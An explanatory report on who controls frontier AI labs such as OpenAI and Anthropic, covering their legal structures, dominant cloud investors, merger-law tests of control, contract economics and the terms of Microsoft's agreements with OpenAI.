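# Who controls an AI lab that depends on a dominant investor

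## What does it mean to control an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two leading labs, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), began with a public mission. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and *Our structure* still gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) "benefits all of humanity". A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

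Both labs then got much of their money and computing power from a few far larger companies, mainly Microsoft for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. These companies answer to their own shareholders and sell AI products that compete with the labs'. A dominant investor is an outside company like these whose money, computing power or contracts a lab could not quickly replace.

Looking up who owns how much of OpenAI or Anthropic gives the wrong answer about who decides what the lab does.

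### Four kinds of control

In a family bakery, the owner of 60% of the shares collects 60% of the profit, elects the directors, probably runs the shop, and can buy flour anywhere. Nobody needs to ask which of these amounts to control, because one person has them all. At a frontier lab, they are often split among several parties.

A share of an AI lab's profits gives its holder a reason to care what the lab does, but does not by itself give any power to decide it. Votes for directors give formal control, the legal power to decide, because directors can dismiss the chief executive and must approve the largest decisions. Executives have operational control, the daily power to choose research, products, releases and staff, for as long as the directors keep them in place. A lab also needs cash, customers and, above all, compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.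 Supplying compute carries no vote, but if the lab can't get it elsewhere, its executives will think hard about what the supplier wants before they plan anything.

Microsoft's position at OpenAI in 2024 shows that an investor can have a large claim on a lab's profits and supply its compute without having board votes or a formal role in daily management. The Decoder, in *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, put Microsoft's reported claim on OpenAI's profits at roughly 49%. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recorded in its March 2025 merger decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, that Microsoft had no right to appoint a director and that OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled day-to-day management. Until January 2025, Microsoft was also the exclusive supplier of compute for all of OpenAI's research and products.

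By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, though it held only 26% of the shares in OpenAI's business in October 2025. Anthropic has gone further in separating votes from money. Its seven co-founders, through a company they own together, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no claim on profits.

### Whom do directors serve?

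A board of directors is a small group at the top of a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves decisions such as the budget, the issue of new shares or a sale of the company, but it does not run the business from day to day. The company's legal form determines whose interests directors must serve when they use these powers.

Google's parent, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a comparison of the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors of such a corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may spend money on safety or turn down a contract, and American courts seldom second-guess these decisions, but directors must be able to defend them as good for stockholders in the long run.

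A nonprofit has no stockholders. Nobody may take its profits out, and its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose. A state attorney general usually enforces those duties, since there are no owners to sue directors who neglect that purpose. A nonprofit may own a business and, as its parent, choose that business's directors. A nonprofit has one serious weakness as a way to build frontier AI. It can accept donations and loans, but it cannot sell shares in itself.

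From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI dealt with this weakness through a capped-profit company. The nonprofit created a subsidiary in which outsiders could invest, limited what each investor could earn, and reserved the excess for itself. The first investors' limit was a hundred times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors also governed the subsidiary and owed their duty to the mission ahead of the investors' returns.

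In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group PBC. Anthropic is also a PBC. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders and no cap on their returns. As Anthropic states in its filing, a PBC's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter.

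Delaware law, under which both companies are incorporated, requires directors of a PBC to balance the three interests but does not rank them. The directors may openly give up revenue for the mission, which would be awkward for directors of an ordinary corporation. They may also conclude that revenue has to come first this year, and an outsider would struggle to prove them wrong. OpenAI describes the obligation in firmer terms, as a requirement "to advance its stated mission". Its directors do have a firmer duty when they decide on safety and security, because OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general require them to consider only the mission. On all other decisions, the PBC form permits directors to put the mission first but does not require it.

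The law requires directors to serve the company, not whoever elected them. A director of OpenAI Group owes duties to OpenAI Group, even though the Foundation made the appointment. The same rule applies to the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company that chooses a majority of its board. Such electors influence directors mainly through the threat of replacing them. OpenAI's case is more complicated because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they have the duties of charity directors as well as those of directors of a public benefit corporation.

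### Why the money comes from cloud companies

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to Lévesque, who cites its filings. It has also pledged to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). OpenAI needs at least as much money, and no charity gives grants close to that scale. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a further round.

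In its February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI said it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" to meet demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can supply all three, while a pension fund can supply only capital.

The cloud companies that invest in AI labs own data centres, so they can pay for a stake partly in computing power. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes Microsoft's original deal with OpenAI as a trade of compute for a share of profits. Cloud companies also sell the labs' products through their marketplaces, where they bill the customer and pass on the proceeds after taking a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously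 serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Much of the money Microsoft invests in OpenAI comes back as sales. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. An investor that expects to recover its money this way can offer better terms than one that does not. The investor can also depend on the lab, since few companies would lightly risk a tenth of their revenue.

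AI labs can also raise money from investors that aren't cloud companies. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, as the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Microsoft had invested a little over $13 billion by early 2025, a fifth as much, and held about twice that share after OpenAI's restructuring that year. Microsoft first invested in 2019, when OpenAI was a small research group with few other offers.

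Siegler thinks that the technology companies stop short of controlling stakes only because control would "raise red flags", but he gives no evidence for this motive. The labs' founders may have refused to sell votes. His suspicion still raises a fair question about how much influence an investor can have without alerting a regulator.

### Three levels of control in UK merger law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has to decide what counts as control before it can review a deal. Its merger guidance of December 2025 sets out three ascending levels of control, which UK law treats as distinct.

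Material influence is the lowest level of control. An investor has it if they can materially influence the company's policy, meaning strategic commercial decisions such as the choice of senior managers, the budget, business plans and major investments. The investor need not have used this influence or be able to affect the day-to-day running of the company. Material influence usually comes from votes. A holder of more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which need three-quarters of the votes cast. If only 60% of all votes are cast, a holder with just over 15% can do the same. Board seats can also give material influence, as can loans or supply contracts that make the company dependent on the investor.

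The CMA treats dependence on an investor as material influence only if it enables the investor to influence strategic commercial decisions. An investor normally does not have material influence if it holds only the protections that minority shareholders usually get, such as access to certain information.

De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of its votes. If only 60% of votes are cast, as in the earlier example, an investor with 35% of all votes has more than half of those cast and wins every ordinary ballot. Other facts can also matter, such as a company following an expert investor's advice more than the investor's shareholding would seem to warrant. The CMA concedes that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, which leaves it considerable room for judgement. In its 2025 decision, it found that Microsoft had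 a high level of material influence over OpenAI, but not de facto control.

Legal control, which the CMA also calls a controlling interest, generally means more than 50% of the votes. Only one shareholder can have it, though another may also have material influence over the company.

The CMA's scale is useful, but it was not designed for mission-led labs. It grades power over commercial policy because the CMA regulates competition. A lab might be unable to act against its own commercial interest even if its investor lacked de facto control, and the CMA would have no reason to object. The scale also works best where votes follow shares. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the power to elect directors comes from special rights, so an investor's percentage stake is a poor guide to its control, and any assessment has to rely mostly on how dependent the lab is on the investor.

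### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table gives the latest published stakes, which come from different dates. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI is from October 2025. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 alone would reduce that to about 23.5% if Microsoft bought none of the new shares. Amazon's 5% stake in OpenAI comes from a Financial Times report cited by Insider Monkey in *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026). The Anthropic figures are the company's projections for just after its stock-market listing in November 2026. Amazon also holds loans to Anthropic that it may convert into shares, and converting all of them would raise its Anthropic stake to 23.8%, Technopolis News reported.

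| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others (2015) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others (2021) |
| Legal form today | PBC with a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation | PBC with a trust, the LTBT, that elects most directors |
| Largest outside investors | Microsoft, about 27% (October 2025); SoftBank, about 13% (November 2026); Amazon, about 5% (July 2026) | Amazon, 14.7%; Google, 13.7% |
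| Who elects the board | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | The LTBT elects a majority; the co-founders' 50.1% vote decides the rest |

No company in the row of investors appears in the row below it, so the missions look well protected as far as formal control goes. Lévesque argues that this makes no difference in the end, because the leading AI companies resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest" whatever their legal form. Evidence could support or refute her claim if the question is specific enough: when the mission and revenue conflict, who can decide in favor of the mission, and what would be lost by doing so?

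A decision can show who controls a lab only if the mission conflicts with the lab's commercial interests. Any careful manufacturer would delay a faulty product, and much safety work recovers its cost by improving a lab's reputation. An identifiable person or body must also have the power to choose the mission, and choosing it must lose the lab something, such as sales, an investor's next instalment, staff, or compute that goes to a rival. The best evidence against Lévesque would be a decision to give up available money, which the directors or executives justified by the mission and which still stood a year later. If they had to reverse such a decision after an investor objected, that would strongly support her view. Unused powers are harder to interpret, because trustees who have never removed a director may have had no objections, or may have expected to lose.

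## How can an investor influence a lab whose board it does not elect?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't dismiss a director of OpenAI or Anthropic, but they have contracts with the labs and own assets that the labs need. They can use a contractual right, such as a veto over a sale, or threaten to withhold something that no contract obliges them to provide. Outsiders seldom see such threats, since a lab that expects one may give way before anyone makes it. The best public evidence on the contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, who read the companies' confidential documents.

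### Who decides what a contract leaves open?

No contract can provide for everything that might happen to a lab. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, imagines a computer manufacturer and a software producer who signed a contract in 1980. They would have needed a clause about the rise of the internet, which hardly anyone foresaw. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Similarly, a lab that signs a ten-year agreement for compute can't list the chips and products it will care about in year eight.

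Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the owner of an asset decides any matter concerning it that a contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well, but the contract has no provision for a second print run. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, the publisher can still offer to pay for a second run, but the printer's power to refuse will get it a larger share of the profit.

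When a cloud company invests in an AI lab, each owns something the other wants. The cloud company owns the data centres, so if the lab needs twice the compute it contracted for, the cloud company decides whether to supply it. But the lab owns its models, and if the contract doesn't mention safety filters, it can refuse the cloud company's request for a version with weaker ones.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset, and shows that this can give the owner power over people who need the asset. In its example, a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon, wants. Learning it would cost the chef 100 and be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef expects to split the 240 equally with the skipper and the tycoon. His share would be 80, so he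 doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has no part in the bargaining, so the chef expects 120 and learns it.

In Hart and Moore's example, a chef serves a tycoon better when the tycoon controls access to the yacht. By the same reasoning, researchers who need a particular data centre have a motive to favour projects its owner likes, even if somebody else pays their salaries. But Hart and Moore assumed that there were no other yachts nearby. Researchers who could move their work to another cloud would have much less reason to please the data centre's owner.

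An investor could influence a lab through what economists call hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed itself. A lab commits itself when it writes software for one company's chips or plans a product around one company's data centres. Grossman and Hart showed that the possibility of hold-up changes behaviour even if negotiations never fail. In their model, managers deciding how to invest give half the weight to what the investment would be worth if talks broke down. A lab in this position might spend heavily to keep its software portable between clouds, even if it never moves.

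### What would a break cost each side?

A party's outside option is what it would have left if it broke off the relationship. Suppose cooperation between a lab and its investor is worth 100, the investor's outside option is worth 10, and the lab's is worth nothing. Together they have 90 more than they would have apart. Grossman and Hart assumed that the parties split such a gain equally, so each gets its outside option plus half the gain. The lab gets 45 and the investor gets 55.

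If the lab instead has an outside option of 40, perhaps because another cloud company would take it on, the gain from cooperating falls to 50. The lab then gets 40 plus half of that gain, which is 65. In general, if cooperation is worth V and the outside options of the lab and investor are L and I, the lab gets L + (V − L − I)/2. If the two stop cooperating, the lab loses (V − L − I)/2.

| | Lab has no outside option | Lab has an outside option of 40 |
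|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating | 90 | 50 |
| Lab's share | 45 | 65 |
| Investor's share | 55 | 35 |
| Cost of a break to the lab | 45 | 25 |
| Cost of a break to the investor | 45 | 25 |

Suppose the lab's directors want to delay a product for safety reasons, and the delay is worth 35 to them. The investor threatens to leave if they delay it. A lab without an outside option would lose 45, more than the delay is worth, so it gives in. A lab with an outside option of 40 would lose only 25, so it delays the product, even if it has the same mission, directors and voting rules as the first lab.

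This assumes that the directors believe the investor's threat to leave, but they have good reason to doubt it. With an equal split, the investor would lose exactly as much from a break as the lab would. If the lab has no outside option and the investor would lose 45 by leaving but only 30 from the delay, the investor would do better to accept the delay. Directors who worked this out could ignore the threat.

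The investor's threat to leave is more believable when the lab has an outside option. The investor would lose only 25 by leaving now, compared with 30 from the delay. It would therefore leave unless the lab paid it at least 5 to stay, and the lab could pay up to 25 before a break became the better choice. The delay still goes ahead, but the lab pays the investor an amount in that range. A second supplier thus makes it easier for the lab to hold out and for the investor to leave.

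An investor can also threaten to do things that would hurt it less than leaving, such as delivering new chips late, giving other customers priority, or staying out of the next funding round. These might barely hurt a large cloud company but make a lab lose its lead over competitors. The equal split is also a simplification, because a lab that must pay for a training run this month can't bargain as patiently as a company with thousands of other customers.

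Nobody outside the lab can observe the 35 either. Directors who want to keep a safety measure have a strong incentive to insist they would sacrifice anything for it, so an investor has good reason to doubt them.

### Money that comes in stages

In the example, the lab could keep its delay by paying the investor, but a young company often has no money to do so. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, studied a rich investor and an entrepreneur with no wealth. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about non-monetary returns from the project. A founder attached to a public mission fits this description of the entrepreneur well.

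A contract between an entrepreneur and an investor can't settle every future decision, so it matters who will make the remaining ones. Aghion and Bolton's solution was to let control depend on events. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, explains that ordinary debt works this way. The entrepreneur stays in charge while the company pays its debts, and the lender gains control if it defaults. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment* showed that the main result of the 1992 model requires an extra condition, so it doesn't hold in general. The pattern is still familiar in practice, and Hart likewise describes shareholders as having the decision rights while a firm is solvent and creditors as acquiring them when it defaults.

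Venture capitalists, who finance young companies in return for shares, can also arrange for control to change hands in stages. Kaplan and Strömberg studied their contracts in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) and, according to Bolton, found common clauses that separate claims on a company's cash from rights of control, as the 1992 model predicts. Separating money from votes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is therefore not unusual in itself, but it is unusual for so many of the votes to belong to people whose job is to protect a mission.

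An investor can gain similar influence without receiving any votes by paying in instalments. If it promises $10 billion and pays $2 billion now, the lab has a reason to keep the investor content until the last payment arrives. That reason is strongest if the contract lets the investor stop paying when the lab misses a target or changes its structure. An investor that has paid in full still has some of this influence if the lab will soon need more money.

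Frontier labs have to raise money very often because their costs rise so fast. In April 2024 remarks that FTC staff quoted, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected those of 2025 and 2026 to cost $5 billion or $10 billion.

The obvious way for a lab to protect itself is to save cash. Bolton notes that in his and Aghion's model, an entrepreneur whose investor has control may benefit from saving, because she can then pay the investor to accept a choice that she values for its own sake. A lab can't do this if it spends each instalment on compute as soon as the money arrives.

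### What the contracts contained

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and related internal documents. A year later its staff reported their findings, based mostly on material the companies supplied by September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so readers can't always tell which lab accepted it. The staff did not determine whether anyone had broken the law.

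An approval right is a contractual power to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the lab or a change in its legal structure. An investor can use it to stop a decision, or can consent in return for something unrelated, such as a larger order for compute. Because consent can be traded this way, approval rights are valuable even to an investor that has no objection to the decision.

A consultation right is weaker, because the lab must listen but may still refuse. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives advise the lab, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies used such rights to differing degrees. The published findings show that the investors had access to decision-makers but include no case in which this advice changed a lab's decision, so it is unclear how much the access mattered.

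An exclusive supply contract bars a lab from buying compute elsewhere, which leaves it with poor alternatives to its supplier for as long as the contract lasts. Technical obstacles can make switching difficult even after that. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon rents out its own AI chips only through its own cloud, and programmers need special software to use them. A lab that built its systems around those chips would have to change both its cloud and its code to switch providers.

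The FTC staff concluded that such terms could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, but this part of their report drew a partial dissent. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip the staff's discussion of future implications or treat it "with tremendous skepticism", because he thought a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. But all five commissioners voted to publish the report, according to the FTC, and neither Ferguson nor Holyoak disputed its account of what the contracts contained. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" about the cloud companies' significant role in shaping AI products.

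Ferguson's caution about prediction was reasonable, because OpenAI has since found other suppliers. But the contracts could still have done harm while they lasted, since a lab may have to make its most important safety decision in a year when it can't yet switch suppliers.

At least one contract also restricted how a lab released its models. The lab could not launch a new model directly to its own customers before launching it on its partner's cloud, and it could not offer them a substantially better model than the partner's cloud had. This comes closer to operational control than anything else the FTC staff described. A lab that wanted to test a risky model on a small group of its own customers might have needed its investor's agreement.

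The labs promised to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $3 billion to Google. FTC staff collected these figures from press reports and company announcements.

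At least one cloud company had publicly described its investment and cloud contract as separate decisions, but the internal documents suggested that several companies saw them as linked. One company put the "large" cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership.

A lab can't use money it has promised to one cloud company to develop a relationship with another. The arrangement also protects the investor if the lab fails. One cloud company noted that it could resell the equipment it had built for its partner or use it itself. In the earlier example, that ability would raise the investor's outside option. If the option rose from 10 to 40 and the lab still had none, the investor's share would rise from 55 to 70, and it would lose 30 from a break instead of 45. The lab would also lose only 30, but only because it was already getting worse terms.

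Several partnerships included licences that gave the cloud company access to the lab's models, training methods or code, and in some cases the right to sell products based on them. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. One document described employees who worked inside the partner company as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

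Such a licence makes the lab easier to replace, and more so each year as the investor's engineers learn. Depending on its terms, it may also let an investor that already has a copy of a new model sell it after the lab's directors have judged it too dangerous to sell. If the lab's mission includes keeping dangerous systems off the market, those terms could matter more than the size of the investor's stake.

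**Revenue shares.** The FTC staff found that the cloud companies had certain rights to share in the labs' revenue as well as their profits. An investor with a revenue share can gain from a product that loses the lab money. Suppose the investor takes 20% of sales, and the lab is considering a product that would bring in $100 million and cost $90 million to run. The investor would collect $20 million and the lab would lose $10 million, so the investor would press for a launch that the lab should reject on commercial grounds alone. A revenue share also leaves the lab with less cash, which makes it harder for the lab to refuse the investor later.

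All three cloud companies sell the labs' models on platforms where they also offer their own. At least one tracked how often its customers chose its own models over those of outside developers, and used the figures in business decisions. One cloud company wrote that its partner lab "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Documents that FTC staff read suggest the labs offered their models on these platforms partly to reach more business customers. A lab that quarrels with one of these companies may therefore lose customers as well as compute.

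An investor that resells the lab's models and also builds competing ones can have conflicting interests. It earns more from reselling if the lab's models are the best available, though it would like its own models to be the best. Its interest in reselling gives the lab some protection, but only until the investor's own models are good enough to keep the customers.

### Formal and real authority

A lab's directors could, in principle, resist all of this, because they have the legal power to decide, but that power is of little use if they don't know enough to exercise it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who can always overrule a subordinate will still usually approve what he proposes if she knows much less about the options than he does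 and their aims aren't too far apart, because she fears choosing something worse.

In their model, the superior and the subordinate each have some chance of learning what the available projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, nothing happens. Suppose a board is informed about 20% of decisions and the executives about 90%. The board's preference then prevails 20% of the time and the executives' 72% of the time (90% of the remaining 80%), even though the board could overrule the executives every time. In the other 8% of cases, nobody acts.

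Superiors who are overloaded or rushed lose more real authority to their subordinates, and directors of a frontier lab can expect to be both often. Directors should approve the executives' proposals only if they believe those proposals are good for the mission on average. If they stop believing this, they should refuse proposals even when they can't judge the details.

The model doesn't directly cover investors, because an investor isn't the board's subordinate. But an investor can still influence what the executives propose. If they know a project needs compute the investor won't supply, they have little reason to put it before the board. The directors then choose freely among options that already suit the investor. According to FTC staff, at least one cloud company saw its partner's revenue trends every week, possibly more often than the lab's outside directors did.

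A board can try to regain real authority by learning more, for example by hiring technical staff who report only to the directors. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that a subordinate whose goals differ from her superior's may tell him less if he can use the information to overrule her. A board determined to put the mission first may therefore have to find out for itself what its executives, and the investor they depend on, do not want it to know.

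## What rights did Microsoft hold over OpenAI?

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI are unusually well documented. The CMA studied them for more than a year, and Elon Musk's lawyers obtained emails, agreements and sworn testimony about them for a lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk lost against both companies, Fortune (2026) reported. The evidence is still useful, though GeekWire, a technology news site that read more than 200 of the documents, cautioned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

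### Why Microsoft invested

Before 2019, Microsoft had little power over OpenAI because OpenAI could easily change cloud suppliers. In 2016, OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, where it got $50 million of compute for a $10 million commitment. Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, then negotiated a $50 million donation of compute from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved. A year later, it wanted far more chips to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft found this too expensive, so OpenAI took the project to Google.

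Microsoft's executives weren't sure they wanted OpenAI's business. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train AI models. Google's progress changed his mind. In June 2019 he wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's.

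That month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire, Scott wrote in an appendix to their memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a customer whose needs would help Microsoft learn what kind of data centres to build. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, thought the company should develop its own AI instead. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that other potential investors had already declined to invest in OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026).

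To achieve these aims, Microsoft needed to use OpenAI's technology and to learn from running the computers OpenAI used. The contracts let it do both, so it didn't need to choose OpenAI's directors.

### The agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023

Microsoft made its three main investments in OpenAI under successive agreements, each replacing the one before. A federal judge set out the sums and profit caps in the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. The CMA described most of the other terms in its 2025 decision.

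| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invested | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap on its return | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
| Cap as a multiple of the investment | 20 | 6 | 6 at first |
| Right to appoint a director of the nonprofit | Yes | Yes | No |

The three profit caps add up to $92 billion on $13 billion invested. GeekWire reported from the trial that in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board this figure as the projected return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a goal, but it was also the most the contracts then allowed. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

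Hood had doubted from the start that the caps would matter. In July 2019 she wrote that OpenAI's cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". All investors together could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the profits. The 20% annual increase loosened the 2023 cap further. If the increases compounded, the cap would grow from $60 billion to $124 billion after four years and $372 billion after ten, so any delay in paying Microsoft would have cost the nonprofit money.

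Hood was only partly right. In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped claim for 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, a stake worth $135 billion on paper. By then the three caps totaled about $104 billion, assuming the first increase took effect in January 2025. OpenAI had grown enough for the caps to cost Microsoft money at about the time the restructuring removed them.

The caps also applied only to the return on Microsoft's investment, not to what it earned by selling cloud services to OpenAI. Hood expected those sales to earn Microsoft far more than the investment would if OpenAI succeeded.

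**Cloud supply.** OpenAI had used three clouds in two years, but the 2019 agreement made Microsoft the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and its business. Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and later agreements added more. Under the 2023 agreement, due to run until 2030, OpenAI had to buy the capacity of these machines and host all its models and services on Azure.

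The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft alone a licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it as open source. OpenAI's founders had said in 2015 that they would seek to open-source their technology for the public benefit, so a contract with an investor directly restricted part of the mission they had set. It's less clear that Microsoft changed the outcome, since OpenAI may have wanted to keep the model closed anyway.

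Microsoft's rights then grew to cover nearly all of OpenAI's technology. By 2023 its licence was exclusive, meaning that only OpenAI had the same rights. Each company could sell products based on the technology, subject to restrictions, and they shared revenue from those sales. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI kept exclusive rights to that until a later deal changed the terms.

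Nadella testified about two less-publicized rights, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. Microsoft could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees. It could also take part in "major decisions" that affected its ability to sell the technology.

The first two agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint a board director, but it never did. It gave up that right in the third agreement, when it was investing five times as much as in 2021. Its contracts already gave it technology, revenue and access to senior managers. A director would have had one vote among several and would have owed duties to the nonprofit's mission.

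### What stayed with the nonprofit?

The nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed OpenAI's business, so the nonprofit's directors kept formal control. OpenAI chose its own research and which models to develop. Any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", but the 2023 agreement still left the nonprofit in charge.

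After creating the for-profit business in 2019, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The nonprofit's directors could overrule the executives, but they had no staff of their own to advise them on when to do so.

Nadella told jurors that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to OpenAI's technology without operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). Musk's lawyers pointed to a remark Nadella made around the time of Altman's dismissal in 2023, that Microsoft was above, below and around OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer replied that Nadella had been expressing support for OpenAI and for Microsoft's own customers, Courthouse News reported. Notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 also contain the words "we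 are effectively owning", which the judge could only presume referred to OpenAI. The contracts are better evidence than the remark or the notes, because an executive reassuring customers has good reason to exaggerate and half a sentence in someone's notes could mean several things.

### The next instalment

Microsoft also had influence because OpenAI expected to need more of its money. In February 2021, during negotiations over the second investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He hoped this would make Microsoft enthusiastic about investing soon.

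The clearest example comes from 2022, when the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president there. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach that goal to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with companies.

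This evidence reached the court through Altman, who may have wanted the revenue himself and used Microsoft to justify seeking it. But employees worked towards a target they believed Microsoft had set.

By contrast, texts about ChatGPT's first paid subscription don't show much influence by Microsoft. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like it to start, and Nadella answered that sooner was best. Altman had already said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month. OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February.

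### Nadella's fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft was becoming dependent on OpenAI as well. In April 2022, while preparing the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had used an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, in its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry that IBM's machine had created.

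Nadella told the jury that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. Choosing OpenAI meant taking scarce chips from Microsoft's own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door" and said that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said this was why he wanted access to the technology and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.

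Some of the rights that look like power over OpenAI therefore also protected Microsoft against OpenAI. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the licence improved Microsoft's outside option, and exclusive cloud supply weakened OpenAI's.

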